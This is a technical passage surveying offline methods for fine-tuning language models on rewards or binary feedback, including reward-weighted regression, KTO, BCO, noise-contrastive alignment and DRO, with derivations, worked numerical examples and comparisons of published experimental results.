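The effective share equals exp(−2 KL), so each additional nat of KL divergence shrinks the effective sample by a factor of more than seven. The method's main weakness is that it hardly changes the policy when β is large and uses almost none of the data when β is small.

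With bounded rewards, the effective share can't fall below the proportion of responses that have the top reward. In the four-response example, the share is 41% at β = 1 and 11% at β = 0.25. Its minimum is 10%, the reference probability of D.

If rewards are Gaussian, keeping the top 1.8% of examples leaves as many effective examples as weighting at σ/β = 2, but raises the average reward by 2.45σ instead of 2σ. It also raises the KL divergence to 4 nats instead of 2. A developer who is short of data and cares little about KL divergence may therefore do better with filtering.

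### Lowering the probability of bad responses

A positive weight always pushes a response's probability up, so a bad response becomes less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one and other responses are pushed up more. Fitting the log-ratio equation by least squares can push a response's probability down directly. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the update for each response is proportional to its calibrated target, and it lowers the response's probability if that target is negative.

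| Response | Weight in reward-weighted regression | Calibrated target in log-ratio regression |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.21 | −1.55 |
| B | +0.58 | −0.55 |
| C | +1.57 | +0.45 |
| D | +4.27 | +1.45 |

With enough responses from the reference policy, this difference matters less than it appears from the table. At the start of training, imitating the model's own samples with equal weights doesn't change the model on average. Subtracting one from every weight therefore leaves the average update the same, and gives A an effective weight of −0.79. This holds only on average, and only for samples from the reference policy. If the only response to a prompt is A, written by someone else, weighted training makes A more likely, while log-ratio regression lowers its probability towards 0.085.

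Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHF in an SFT Way* that positive weights make training more stable. If a weight is negative, the model can lower the loss without limit by driving that response's probability towards zero. This is a sound objection to multiplying log-probabilities by signed rewards, but it doesn't apply to squared regression on the log-ratio, which has a finite target and raises a response's probability again if it falls too far.

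### A comparison from 2023, with conditional training

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared filtering and reward-weighted regression with conditional training, which writes the reward into the prompt and trains the model to produce the response that earned it. Bad responses are then useful as examples of low-reward output, and the loss needs no weights or Z(x). To generate text, the user puts a high reward in the prompt.

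Hu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. They took about 100,000 responses from their fine-tuning and preference datasets rather than sampling them from the reference policy. They scored the responses with a reward model and standardised the scores to mean zero and standard deviation one. The filter kept responses that scored above zero, and reward-weighted regression used β = 5 without Z(x). They prompted the conditional model for a score of 5.0, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. PPO was trained online on the same prompts. GPT-4 rated answers to 160 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

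| Method | Average GPT-4 rating | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | not reported |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human reviewers also ranked conditional training and PPO roughly tied for first and reward-weighted regression last, but they placed filtering above the fine-tuned starting model. They judged richness, clarity and tone, but not truthfulness. GPT-4 rated all five answers in one prompt, and the published template lists the conditional model's answer first, which may have raised that model's rating.

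The poor result for reward-weighted regression is weak evidence of how the method performs at a useful setting. With σ/β = 0.2, a response one standard deviation above the mean had a weight of only 1.22, and a response one standard deviation below had 0.82, so the model was in effect imitating the whole mixture, including responses that human raters had rejected. A smaller β or responses from the model itself would have made the test fairer. Conditional training did well on the same data, but Hu and colleagues didn't systematically compare different requested scores, and requesting a score far outside the usual training range won't necessarily produce better text.

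### Reward-weighted training since 2025

Recent work has returned to these ideas partly to explain plain supervised fine-tuning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects it to reinforcement learning through reward-weighted regression. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the supervised fine-tuning gradient as that of online reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which is 1/π(y|x) for the demonstrated response and zero for any other. The implied reward is therefore larger when the model is less likely to write the demonstration. DFT, a method described in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), counteracts this by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token.

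Another method, iw-SFT by Qin and Springenberg, builds on the observation that supervised training on good responses maximises a lower bound on expected reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward of π is E_π_ref[R π/π_ref]. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, this is at least E_π_ref[R(1 + log(π/π_ref))], which is the filtering objective plus a constant. The two are equal when π = π_ref, and the gap grows as π moves away from π_ref. When a good response is ten times as likely under π as under π_ref, it counts for 10 in the expected reward but only 3.3 in the bound. To tighten the bound, iw-SFT weights the examples by π/π_ref, clipped between 0.2 and 1.8. In experiments for *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, iw-SFT behaved much like that paper's method during training but finished with worse results.

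Du and colleagues give the most direct recent test of exponential weights. Their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), uses the loss derived at the start of this section with a new estimate of Z(x). For each prompt, VAR averages exp(R/β) π_ref(y|x) over all the responses in a batch of eight, most of which answer other prompts. Du and colleagues justify this by assuming that the batch is spread uniformly over all possible responses.

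That assumption is implausible. A response to another prompt usually has a tiny probability given this prompt, so this prompt's own response supplies almost the whole sum. Dividing its exp(R/β) by that sum cancels the reward and leaves a weight proportional to 1/π_ref(y|x). The effect will be weaker if the code uses average per-token probabilities, but the published formula uses the probability of the whole response.

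The main experiments trained Llama and Qwen models on a preference dataset of 8,500 examples and tested them on 8,200 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows average scores from the reward model that also supplied the training rewards.

| Model | DPO from base model | VAR from base model | DPO after fine-tuning | VAR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
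| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |

VAR clearly leads DPO when training starts from a base model. Supervised fine-tuning removes most of that lead for these two Llama models, which suggests that VAR's advantage came partly from imitating good responses, something DPO doesn't do. VAR's lead was larger in GPT-4o's judgements when training started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 71% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO's.

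VAR scored 67.3 on Qwen2.5 3B and 61.5 on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 68.2 and 60.3 for online GRPO. A pass through the data took about 40 minutes with VAR and three hours with GRPO. The time per pass doesn't show how long each method takes to reach the same quality.

A second set of experiments used the highest-rated of four responses to each of 10,000 prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, VAR averaged 68.4 across four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, compared with 57.4 for DPO and 61.8 for the base model. But its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 86.1 to 74.3. Changing how Z(x) was estimated made little difference. Batches of two, four and eight gave averages of 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4, and drawing separate samples from the reference policy for each prompt gave 68.3.

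Because this training set contained only the best of four responses, the data was already filtered before VAR applied any weights. The benchmark table has no result for plain supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, so the improvement over DPO could come entirely from the filtering.

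## Learning from single rated responses: KTO and noise-contrastive alignment

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the click records one prompt, one response and one binary label. Without a second response to the same prompt, a training method cannot cancel Z(x) by comparing responses or normalise weights across them. Programs that report only pass or fail also produce binary labels. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and binary classifier optimisation (BCO) train on such labels one response at a time. Noise-contrastive alignment needs several responses per prompt, but it can use numerical scores.

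### The KTO loss

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the shape of its loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them, and losses weigh more than equal gains (2.25 times as much for the median person in a 1992 experiment). Kahneman and Tversky modeled the diminishing effect of each unit with a power function, but this made training numerically unstable, so *KTO* uses the logistic function σ, which also flattens for large gains and large losses.

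In KTO the log-ratio, r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), takes the place of money. With a reference point z₀, the value of a response is

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the user liked it

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the user disliked it

The loss is the average over the dataset of λ_D − v for liked responses and λ_U − v for disliked ones. It decreases as the implied rewards of liked responses rise above the reference point and those of disliked responses fall below it.

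In principle, z₀ is KL(π‖π_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Measuring it would require generating responses from the policy, so KTO uses responses already in the microbatch, the handful of examples the hardware processes together. It attaches each response to another example's prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Every example in the microbatch shares the result, and no gradient passes through it. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate because datasets often include responses for being very good or very bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the estimate from mismatched pairs biased but convenient. They suggest setting z₀ to zero when the reference policy has already learned to imitate the liked responses.

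The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of liked responses (n_D) and disliked responses (n_U). Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With one liked response for every ten disliked ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding bad responses matters most, such as preventing toxic output, they suggest a ratio below 1.

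### A KTO update for two responses

In this example, a microbatch contains a liked response to one prompt and a disliked response to another, with β = 0.1 and λ_D = λ_U = 1. Partway through training, the liked response has a log-ratio of 5 and the disliked one has a log-ratio of −8. Pairing each response with the other prompt gives mismatched log-ratios of 3 and 1, and their mean is z₀ = 2.

| | Liked response | Disliked response |
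|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio r | 5 | −8 |
| Input to σ | 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 | 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0 |
| Value v | 0.574 | 0.731 |
| Loss 1 − v | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| Gradient factor β v(1 − v) | 0.0244 | 0.0197 |

Gradient descent moves the parameters along

0.0244 ∇log π(liked response) − 0.0197 ∇log π(disliked response)

The disliked response gets the smaller push because it is already further on the correct side of the reference point. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, both factors would be 0.025. Setting z₀ to zero in the example would change them to 0.0235 and 0.0214, so at this β the reference point makes little difference to a single step.

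### How KTO departs from the KL-regularised objective

The exact solution assigns a definite number to the log-ratio of every response, and KTO's loss doesn't. Suppose a fraction p of users like a particular response. With equal weights and u = β(r − z₀), the expected loss is

p(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p)σ(u) = p + (1 − 2p)σ(u)

This is linear in σ(u). If 51% of users like the response, the loss keeps falling as u rises, and if 49% like it, the loss keeps falling as u drops. A narrow majority therefore pushes u towards the same extreme as a unanimous one, but less strongly. Only the flattening of σ and the need for probabilities to sum to one limit how far the policy moves. The β in KTO sets how quickly σ flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that in practice it controls drift from the reference policy much as DPO's β does. However, KTO's β is not a penalty per nat of divergence from that policy.

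KTO also lacks a constant for each prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the KL penalty has strength 1. If the reference policy answers correctly 90% of the time, π* multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.07. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, π* multiplies that probability by 2.3. KTO's first update is equally strong in both cases. A quantile reward would distinguish them because it gives a wrong answer a score equal to the reference policy's failure rate. DRO, which Richemond and colleagues tested against KTO, learns a constant for each prompt.

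The true KL divergence would supply some of this information. Under π*, β times the difference between the log-ratio and the prompt's KL divergence equals the response's reward minus the optimal policy's average reward. This equality does not hold in general if the KL divergence is replaced by an average over mismatched responses that every prompt in the microbatch shares.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present one consequence of the departure as an advantage. They prove that when a majority p of raters prefers the first of two responses, the optimal DPO policy can still give the second more probability, whereas a KTO update always shifts probability towards the first. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO does this only if the reference policy makes the second response more than 58 times as likely as the first. In that case π* also gives the second response more probability, because the preference is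 too weak to outweigh the KL penalty for reversing such a ratio. DPO also shifts probability towards the majority's choice relative to the reference policy, so the theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. The result is a reason to prefer KTO only for a developer who doesn't want the KL penalty to keep the minority's choice more likely.

### The original KTO experiments

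Ethayarajh and colleagues first trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on three public preference datasets. To make binary data, they split each pair into a liked and a disliked response. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with responses from the datasets. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while DPO-trained models tended to ramble. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

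A second set of experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses from various models, rated by GPT-4. Training started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and ran for one pass through the data.

| Training | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
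| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

KTO kept most of its lead when trained on one response per prompt, so the lead didn't depend on having both responses in each pair. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores on the two reasoning benchmarks by about four points, a much smaller drop than the one from changing the shape of the value function. However, KTO scored lower than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 versus 36.5).

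To test unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the liked responses and set λ_D to 13.33. KTO still produced a better Llama-7B model than DPO did with all the data. They also trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant conversations with each method and asked human judges to compare the models' answers with the dataset's own. KTO's answers won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's won 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was narrower, at 65.2% to 60.0%, and wasn't significant.

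### Binary classifier optimisation

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a user will like a response. Its score is s = β log(π/π_ref), and the loss is −log σ(s − δ) for a liked response and −log σ(δ − s) for a disliked one. The shift δ is the midpoint between the average scores of liked and disliked responses, estimated with a moving average during training.

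The link to DPO is a short piece of algebra. Take a liked response with score a and a disliked one with score b, and write u = exp(δ − a) and w = exp(b − δ). Then

DPO loss = log(1 + uw)

BCO loss = log(1 + u) + log(1 + w) = log(1 + u + w + uw)

The BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing the BCO loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The gap between the two losses depends on u + w, which is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. At the start of training, the BCO loss is exactly twice the DPO loss.

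This bound concerns two responses to the same prompt, which user feedback rarely contains. If liked and disliked responses come from different kinds of prompts, the classifier can separate them partly by topic. Jung and colleagues tested a correction that weights the examples so that the two sets of prompts match. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B on rated GPT-3.5-turbo responses and measured its win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The win rate was 12.2% with the plain classification loss, 13.8% with the shift added, and 16.2% with both the shift and the correction.

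Unlike KTO's loss, BCO's expected loss is minimized at a finite s when users disagree. If 73% like a response, the minimum is at s = δ + 1. But BCO uses the same δ for every prompt, so it doesn't recover β log Z(x) either.

The two losses also differ on surprising examples. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the probability of a liked response, as a multiple of β, when β = 0.1 and the reference point or shift is zero.

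| Log-ratio of the liked response | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

KTO almost stops learning from a liked response once the model has become very unlikely to produce it. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against mislabelled data, but concede that the model may skip hard but necessary examples. Jung and colleagues regard it as a fault. KTO's behaviour is better suited to labels from careless clicks, and BCO's to labels from a reliable test suite.

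Jung and colleagues also object to replacing a negative reference point with zero, arguing that this keeps the policy too close to where it started. When responses come from the reference policy, their average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever π differs from π_ref. In the four-response example, it is −0.55 under π*.

### KTO and BCO in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 version of the BCO paper compares the methods on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO.

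The third dataset, HelpSteer2, has two responses per prompt, each with a helpfulness score on a five-point scale. For KTO and BCO, Jung and colleagues turned a score of 4 into a thumbs-up and anything lower into a thumbs-down. For DPO, they marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. BCO's lead may come from the fixed threshold, which preserves some information about each response's absolute quality that pairing discards.

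These results conflict with the earlier ablation, in which replacing σ with log σ removed most of KTO's advantage. That variant differs from BCO mainly in its reference point. Tuning may account for some of the conflict. Jung and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every method except the number of passes through the data, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's rate in their main experiments, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

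In Sun and colleagues' chat experiments, KTO trailed DPO at both model sizes, which is consistent with the less favourable view of KTO. On code, the two methods seem almost equal. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with both methods on the same pool of passing and failing programs, and the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.012 on seven measures.

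*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which produces text by gradually filling in masked tokens rather than writing them one after another. The trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another. The corresponding figures for LLaDA-1.5, which was trained on about 350,000 pairs from different data, were 57.2% and 60.3%.

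### Noise-contrastive alignment

Binary labels discard the difference between an acceptable response and an excellent one. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps the scores and assumes K scored responses per prompt. Its two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, train the policy to distinguish the optimal policy's responses from the reference policy's.

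For InfoNCA, imagine K responses in random order, one sampled from π* and the others from π_ref. If response i came from π*, the probability of the whole set is π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) times the product of all K reference probabilities. That product is the same whichever response came from π*, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it was response i is proportional to the ratio alone. The exact solution says that this ratio is exp(R_i/β)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels:

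q_i = exp(R_i/β) / Σ_j exp(R_j/β)

Putting π in place of π* gives the policy's own prediction. With s_i for the log-ratio of response i, that is

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ_i q_i log p_i. As in reward-weighted regression, weighted responses from the reference policy replace samples from π*. If p equals q for every possible set of responses, each log-ratio must be R/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so, as with REBEL, the policy is π*. With two responses and β close to zero, q puts all its weight on the better response and InfoNCA becomes DPO.

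NCA considers one response at a time. If the response is equally likely to have come from π* or π_ref, the probability that it came from π* is

π*/(π* + π_ref) = σ(R/β − log Z(x))

The policy's corresponding prediction is σ(s). Here Z(x) does not cancel, so Chen and colleagues estimate it by averaging exp(R/β) over the K responses. The loss becomes

L_NCA = −Σ_i [ q_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i) ]

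Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives exp(s_i) = K q_i. If the estimate of Z(x) is exact, the resulting s_i is the log-ratio that π* requires, so NCA gives each response its own numerical target.

The estimate can be poor when K is small. If a dataset contains A, B, C and D once each, NCA's targets at β = 1 are log-ratios of −2.05, −1.05, −0.05 and 0.95. The correct values are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. High-scoring responses are more common in this sample than under the reference policy, so the estimate of log Z is 0.5 too high. As a result, C loses a little probability when it should gain some.

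### The probability of the best response

At the start of training, both losses push response i in proportion to q_i − 1/K, InfoNCA twice as hard as NCA. They differ once the log-ratios move away from zero. Lowering every s_i by the same amount leaves InfoNCA's loss unchanged, so it allows likelihood displacement, as DPO's does. By contrast, NCA's target for the best response is log(K q_i), which is never negative because the largest of K weights is at least 1/K.

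Suppose the preferred response in a pair has s = −2 and the other has s = −5. DPO, and hence InfoNCA with β near zero, raises the preferred response's s with a gradient of only 0.05, because the gap between the two responses is already wide. NCA raises it with a gradient of 0.82 and continues until s reaches log 2. Correspondingly, Chen and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses fell during training under DPO and rose under NCA.

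Their code multiplies the log-ratio by a further constant κ that isn't in the derivation, so that s = κ log(π/π_ref). For InfoNCA, this is equivalent to changing the KL penalty from β to κβ. For NCA, it makes the target log-ratio (R/β − log Z(x))/κ, and the probabilities this implies generally don't sum to one. The guarantee that NCA recovers π* therefore holds only at κ = 1, but the experiments used κ = 0.01 by default.

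### Experiments with InfoNCA and NCA

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, using all four responses to each prompt with their ratings from 0 to 10. For comparison, they ran standard DPO, which paired the best response with a random other one, and a version that paired the best response with each of the other three. GPT-4 graded answers to the two-turn questions in MT-Bench out of 10, and human judges compared answers to the same questions with standard DPO's.

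| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2 | not reported |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9 | not reported |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each of three | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

The gains are modest and probably have little to do with the size of the rewards. With the default β of 0.01, a response rated 8 gets e⁵⁰ times the weight of one rated 7.5, so unless the code rescaled the ratings, q was almost exactly one for the top response and zero for the rest. The number of responses seems to have mattered more. Going from two responses per prompt to four raised InfoNCA's MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52. Human judges liked the version of DPO that used all four responses about as much as either new method.

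NCA's clearest success was on reasoning tasks, using ordinary preference pairs. Chen and colleagues trained models on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems with preferred and rejected solutions, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks of reasoning, code and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model, which was also trained on UltraFeedback pairs, rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. Most of NCA's gain came from two sets of simple word problems, on which its scores at least roughly doubled. The larger Mixtral-8×7B fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO but rose to 57.9 with NCA, so most of the gap between the methods came from DPO's decline. Chen and colleagues attribute NCA's advantage to the fact that it raises the probability of preferred responses, which in reasoning data are often the correct solutions. They suggest that DPO may be better suited to general chat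 data, where a preferred response is only the better of two.

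## Learning or estimating the normalising constant: DRO and related methods

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to predict β log Z(x) from the prompt, so it can learn from a dataset with one scored response per prompt. Other methods estimate the constant from samples, either fresh responses from the reference policy or the responses already in the dataset. How well a sampled estimate works depends mostly on the reward distribution.

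### The DRO loss

Richemond and colleagues write V(x) for the second network's output and minimise

L_DRO = ½ E[ ( R(x,y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

where the average runs over the prompts and responses in the dataset. If π = π* and V = β log Z, the exact solution makes the bracket zero for every response. A squared loss can't go below zero, so this is a minimum.

To see when it is the only one, suppose that some other π and V also reach zero loss, and that the dataset's distribution covers exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. Then for every such response

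π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) exp(−V(x)/β)

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 on the left and Z(x) exp(−V(x)/β) on the right, so V(x) must equal β log Z(x). Substituting this back into the equation gives π = π*. The loss needs no extra term to tie V to the policy, because requiring probabilities to sum to one already does so.

The proof fails if the dataset omits some responses. Suppose the data for the four-response prompt contain only A and B, with rewards 0 and 1 and β = 1. Zero loss requires log-ratios of −V and 1 − V, which is possible for any V above about 0.2 because the remaining probability can go to C and D. The problem is worse with one response per prompt, because setting V(x) to that response's reward and leaving the policy unchanged fits the data perfectly.

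DRO avoids this useless solution only because the value network shares its parameters across prompts. If the network can't memorise each reward, it predicts roughly the reward for similar prompts, and the policy has to fit the rest. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that subtracting the group average gives zero loss for every policy when the group has only one member, whereas a shared learned value estimates an average across training examples. A value network large enough to overfit would presumably drift towards memorising the rewards if trained for many passes over the data.

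### What happens when V is wrong

For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of R − β × log-ratio over the dataset's responses to x. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so the initial target for V is the average reward. The target then changes with the policy, and V has to be updated to match. In the four-response example, with responses from the reference policy, the target moves from 1.00 to 1.55.

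Online reinforcement learning also subtracts a predicted reward, but only to reduce noise. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, so subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Offline responses come from a different distribution, where this average is generally not zero, so a wrong V changes the policy that training converges to. The table shows the result for the example prompt if V stays fixed during training and the data contain A to D in their reference proportions.

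| Value used for V | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constant) | 0.218 | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.205 | 1.48 |
| 1.00 (mean reward) | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.300 | 1.80 |
| 1.55 (exact) | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 |

If V is too low, every target log-ratio is too high. The probabilities can't all rise, so the fitted policy is a compromise that stays nearer the reference policy than π* does. Richemond and colleagues bound the damage. If V^π is the best value for the fitted policy π, and μ is the distribution of the data, then |log(π/π*)| is at most

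(2/β) max_y | (V^π(x) − V(x)) (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |

The bound loosens as β shrinks, and it is zero if the policy matches the data.

Some methods accept the error on purpose. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies an iterative method that replaces β log Z with the mean reward, which is much easier to estimate from samples. The caution in the table's middle row is the kind of effect the title calls "implicit regularization". However, the table's example covers every response, unlike a real dataset. If a prompt has only one or two responses in the data and their targets are too high, the model can meet those targets by taking probability from text outside the dataset.

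### The practical algorithm

DRO runs on batches of prompts, responses and rewards. For each example, the networks supply V(x) and the log-ratio, which leave an error of

e = R(x,y) − V(x) − β × log-ratio

The policy's parameters then move along e ∇log π(y|x), and the value network's parameters move along e ∇V(x). If β = 1, the reward is 1.2, V is 0.5 and the log-ratio is 0.3, then the error e is 0.4, so the update raises both the response's probability and V. Differentiating the loss would also multiply the policy's update by β. Richemond and colleagues drop this factor because doing so worked better in practice, and they suspect that the loss is otherwise much more sensitive to one network than to the other.

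Further experiments tested whether V needs its own network and whether it needs to vary between prompts. These runs used T5-Large (770 million parameters) and stopped after 10,000 steps.

| Networks for policy and V | Value | Win rate over starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | varies within the batch | 76.6 |
| Separate | one for the whole batch | 72.1 |
| Shared | varies within the batch | 55.5 |
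| Shared | one for the whole batch | 57.6 |

Sharing a network lowered performance by about 15 to 20 points, far more than sharing one value across the batch did. The top two rows matter more for the theory, since KTO and BCO also use a single reference point for many prompts. Letting V vary by prompt improved performance by a modest 4.5 points and won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single value.

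DRO can also train without a value network. Setting V to its optimum for the current policy turns the loss into half the variance of R − β × log-ratio over responses to the same prompt. Estimating this variance takes at least two responses per prompt, and with exactly two the loss matches REBEL's up to a constant factor. To keep using one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues tried computing the variance across a batch of different prompts. This version could beat the starting model but did worse than DRO with a value network.

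### The T5 experiments

In their main experiments, from 2024, Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, with rewards standardised to mean zero and variance one. KTO needs binary labels, so they marked a response as liked if its reward was above the average for its batch. Both methods started from instruction-tuned T5 models. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the answers to five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

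| Comparison | T5-Large, win rate (%) | T5-XL (3 billion parameters), win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DRO over starting model | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| KTO over starting model | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| DRO over KTO | 63.4 | 57.5 |

The standard deviations for the direct comparisons were 1.0 and 0.8 points, so DRO's lead is unlikely to be noise, though it shrinks at the larger size. Some of the lead may come from the data, since DRO used the full scores while KTO used only whether each score was above or below an average.

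Richemond and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 1 and 5 for KTO and reported the best result, at β = 5. Because 5 was the largest value they tried, a wider search might have improved KTO further. For DRO they used β = 1, which was also the best of the same three values (70.5% at 0.1, 78.9% at 1 and 76.6% at 5). The study covers few tasks and small models, as they acknowledge, so it is weak evidence about how the two methods would compare on current models.

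### Estimating the constant by sampling

A developer who can generate responses before training has an alternative to learning V. The definition of Z(x) weights each exp(R/β) by the response's reference probability, which makes it an average:

Z(x) = E_π_ref[ exp(R(x,y)/β) ]

Matrenok and colleagues point out that this average depends on the responses only through their rewards. The sum over an astronomical number of texts becomes an expectation over one number, the reward of a random reference response. Statisticians call E[exp(tR)] the moment generating function of R, and Z(x) is its value at t = 1/β. Many common distributions have a known formula for it. If rewards are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ,

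β log Z = m + σ²/(2β)

With m = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is exactly 5. Without a formula, the obvious way to estimate it is to sample n reference responses, average exp(R/β), and multiply the logarithm of that average by β. The table gives the approximate average of this estimate for these Gaussian rewards.

| Reference responses sampled | Average estimate of β log Z | Shortfall from 5 |
|---|---|---|
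| 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

At this β, the highest-scoring sample usually makes up most of the average, so the estimate is close to the highest sampled reward minus β log n. The best of ten Gaussian samples is about 1.54 on average, and subtracting 0.23 gives 1.3. But the true Z comes mainly from rewards near σ²/β = 10, ten standard deviations above the mean. Only about one in 10²³ reference responses scores that high.

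Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The usual first-order approximation for the variance is

Var(β log Ẑ) ≈ β² (exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n

where Ẑ is the sample average. At n = 10⁴⁰ it gives a standard deviation of 5.2, about as large as the true value of 5, which fits their figure. But the approximation treats the logarithm as a straight line, so it holds only when Ẑ is already close to Z. That requires n to be far above e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. For ten samples the formula gives an absurd standard deviation of about 10²⁰, when in fact estimates from different sets of ten vary by only about 0.6.

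At any practical sample size, the estimates are all much too low, and averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this bias. For example, a response with a reward of 2 has an exact calibrated target of 2 − 5 = −3 and a log-ratio of −30. A ten-sample estimate changes the target to about 0.7 and the log-ratio to about 7, so training would make the response more likely even though π* makes it far less likely.

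The exact target may not be worth having here. The optimal policy for these rewards has a mean reward ten standard deviations above the reference policy's, at a KL divergence of 50 nats. It lowers the probability of every response that scores below 5, which in practice probably means everything in the dataset. It also depends on the Gaussian formula holding at rewards nobody will observe, and a real reward model may have a ceiling well below them. The small β causes at least as much of the problem as the estimator does.

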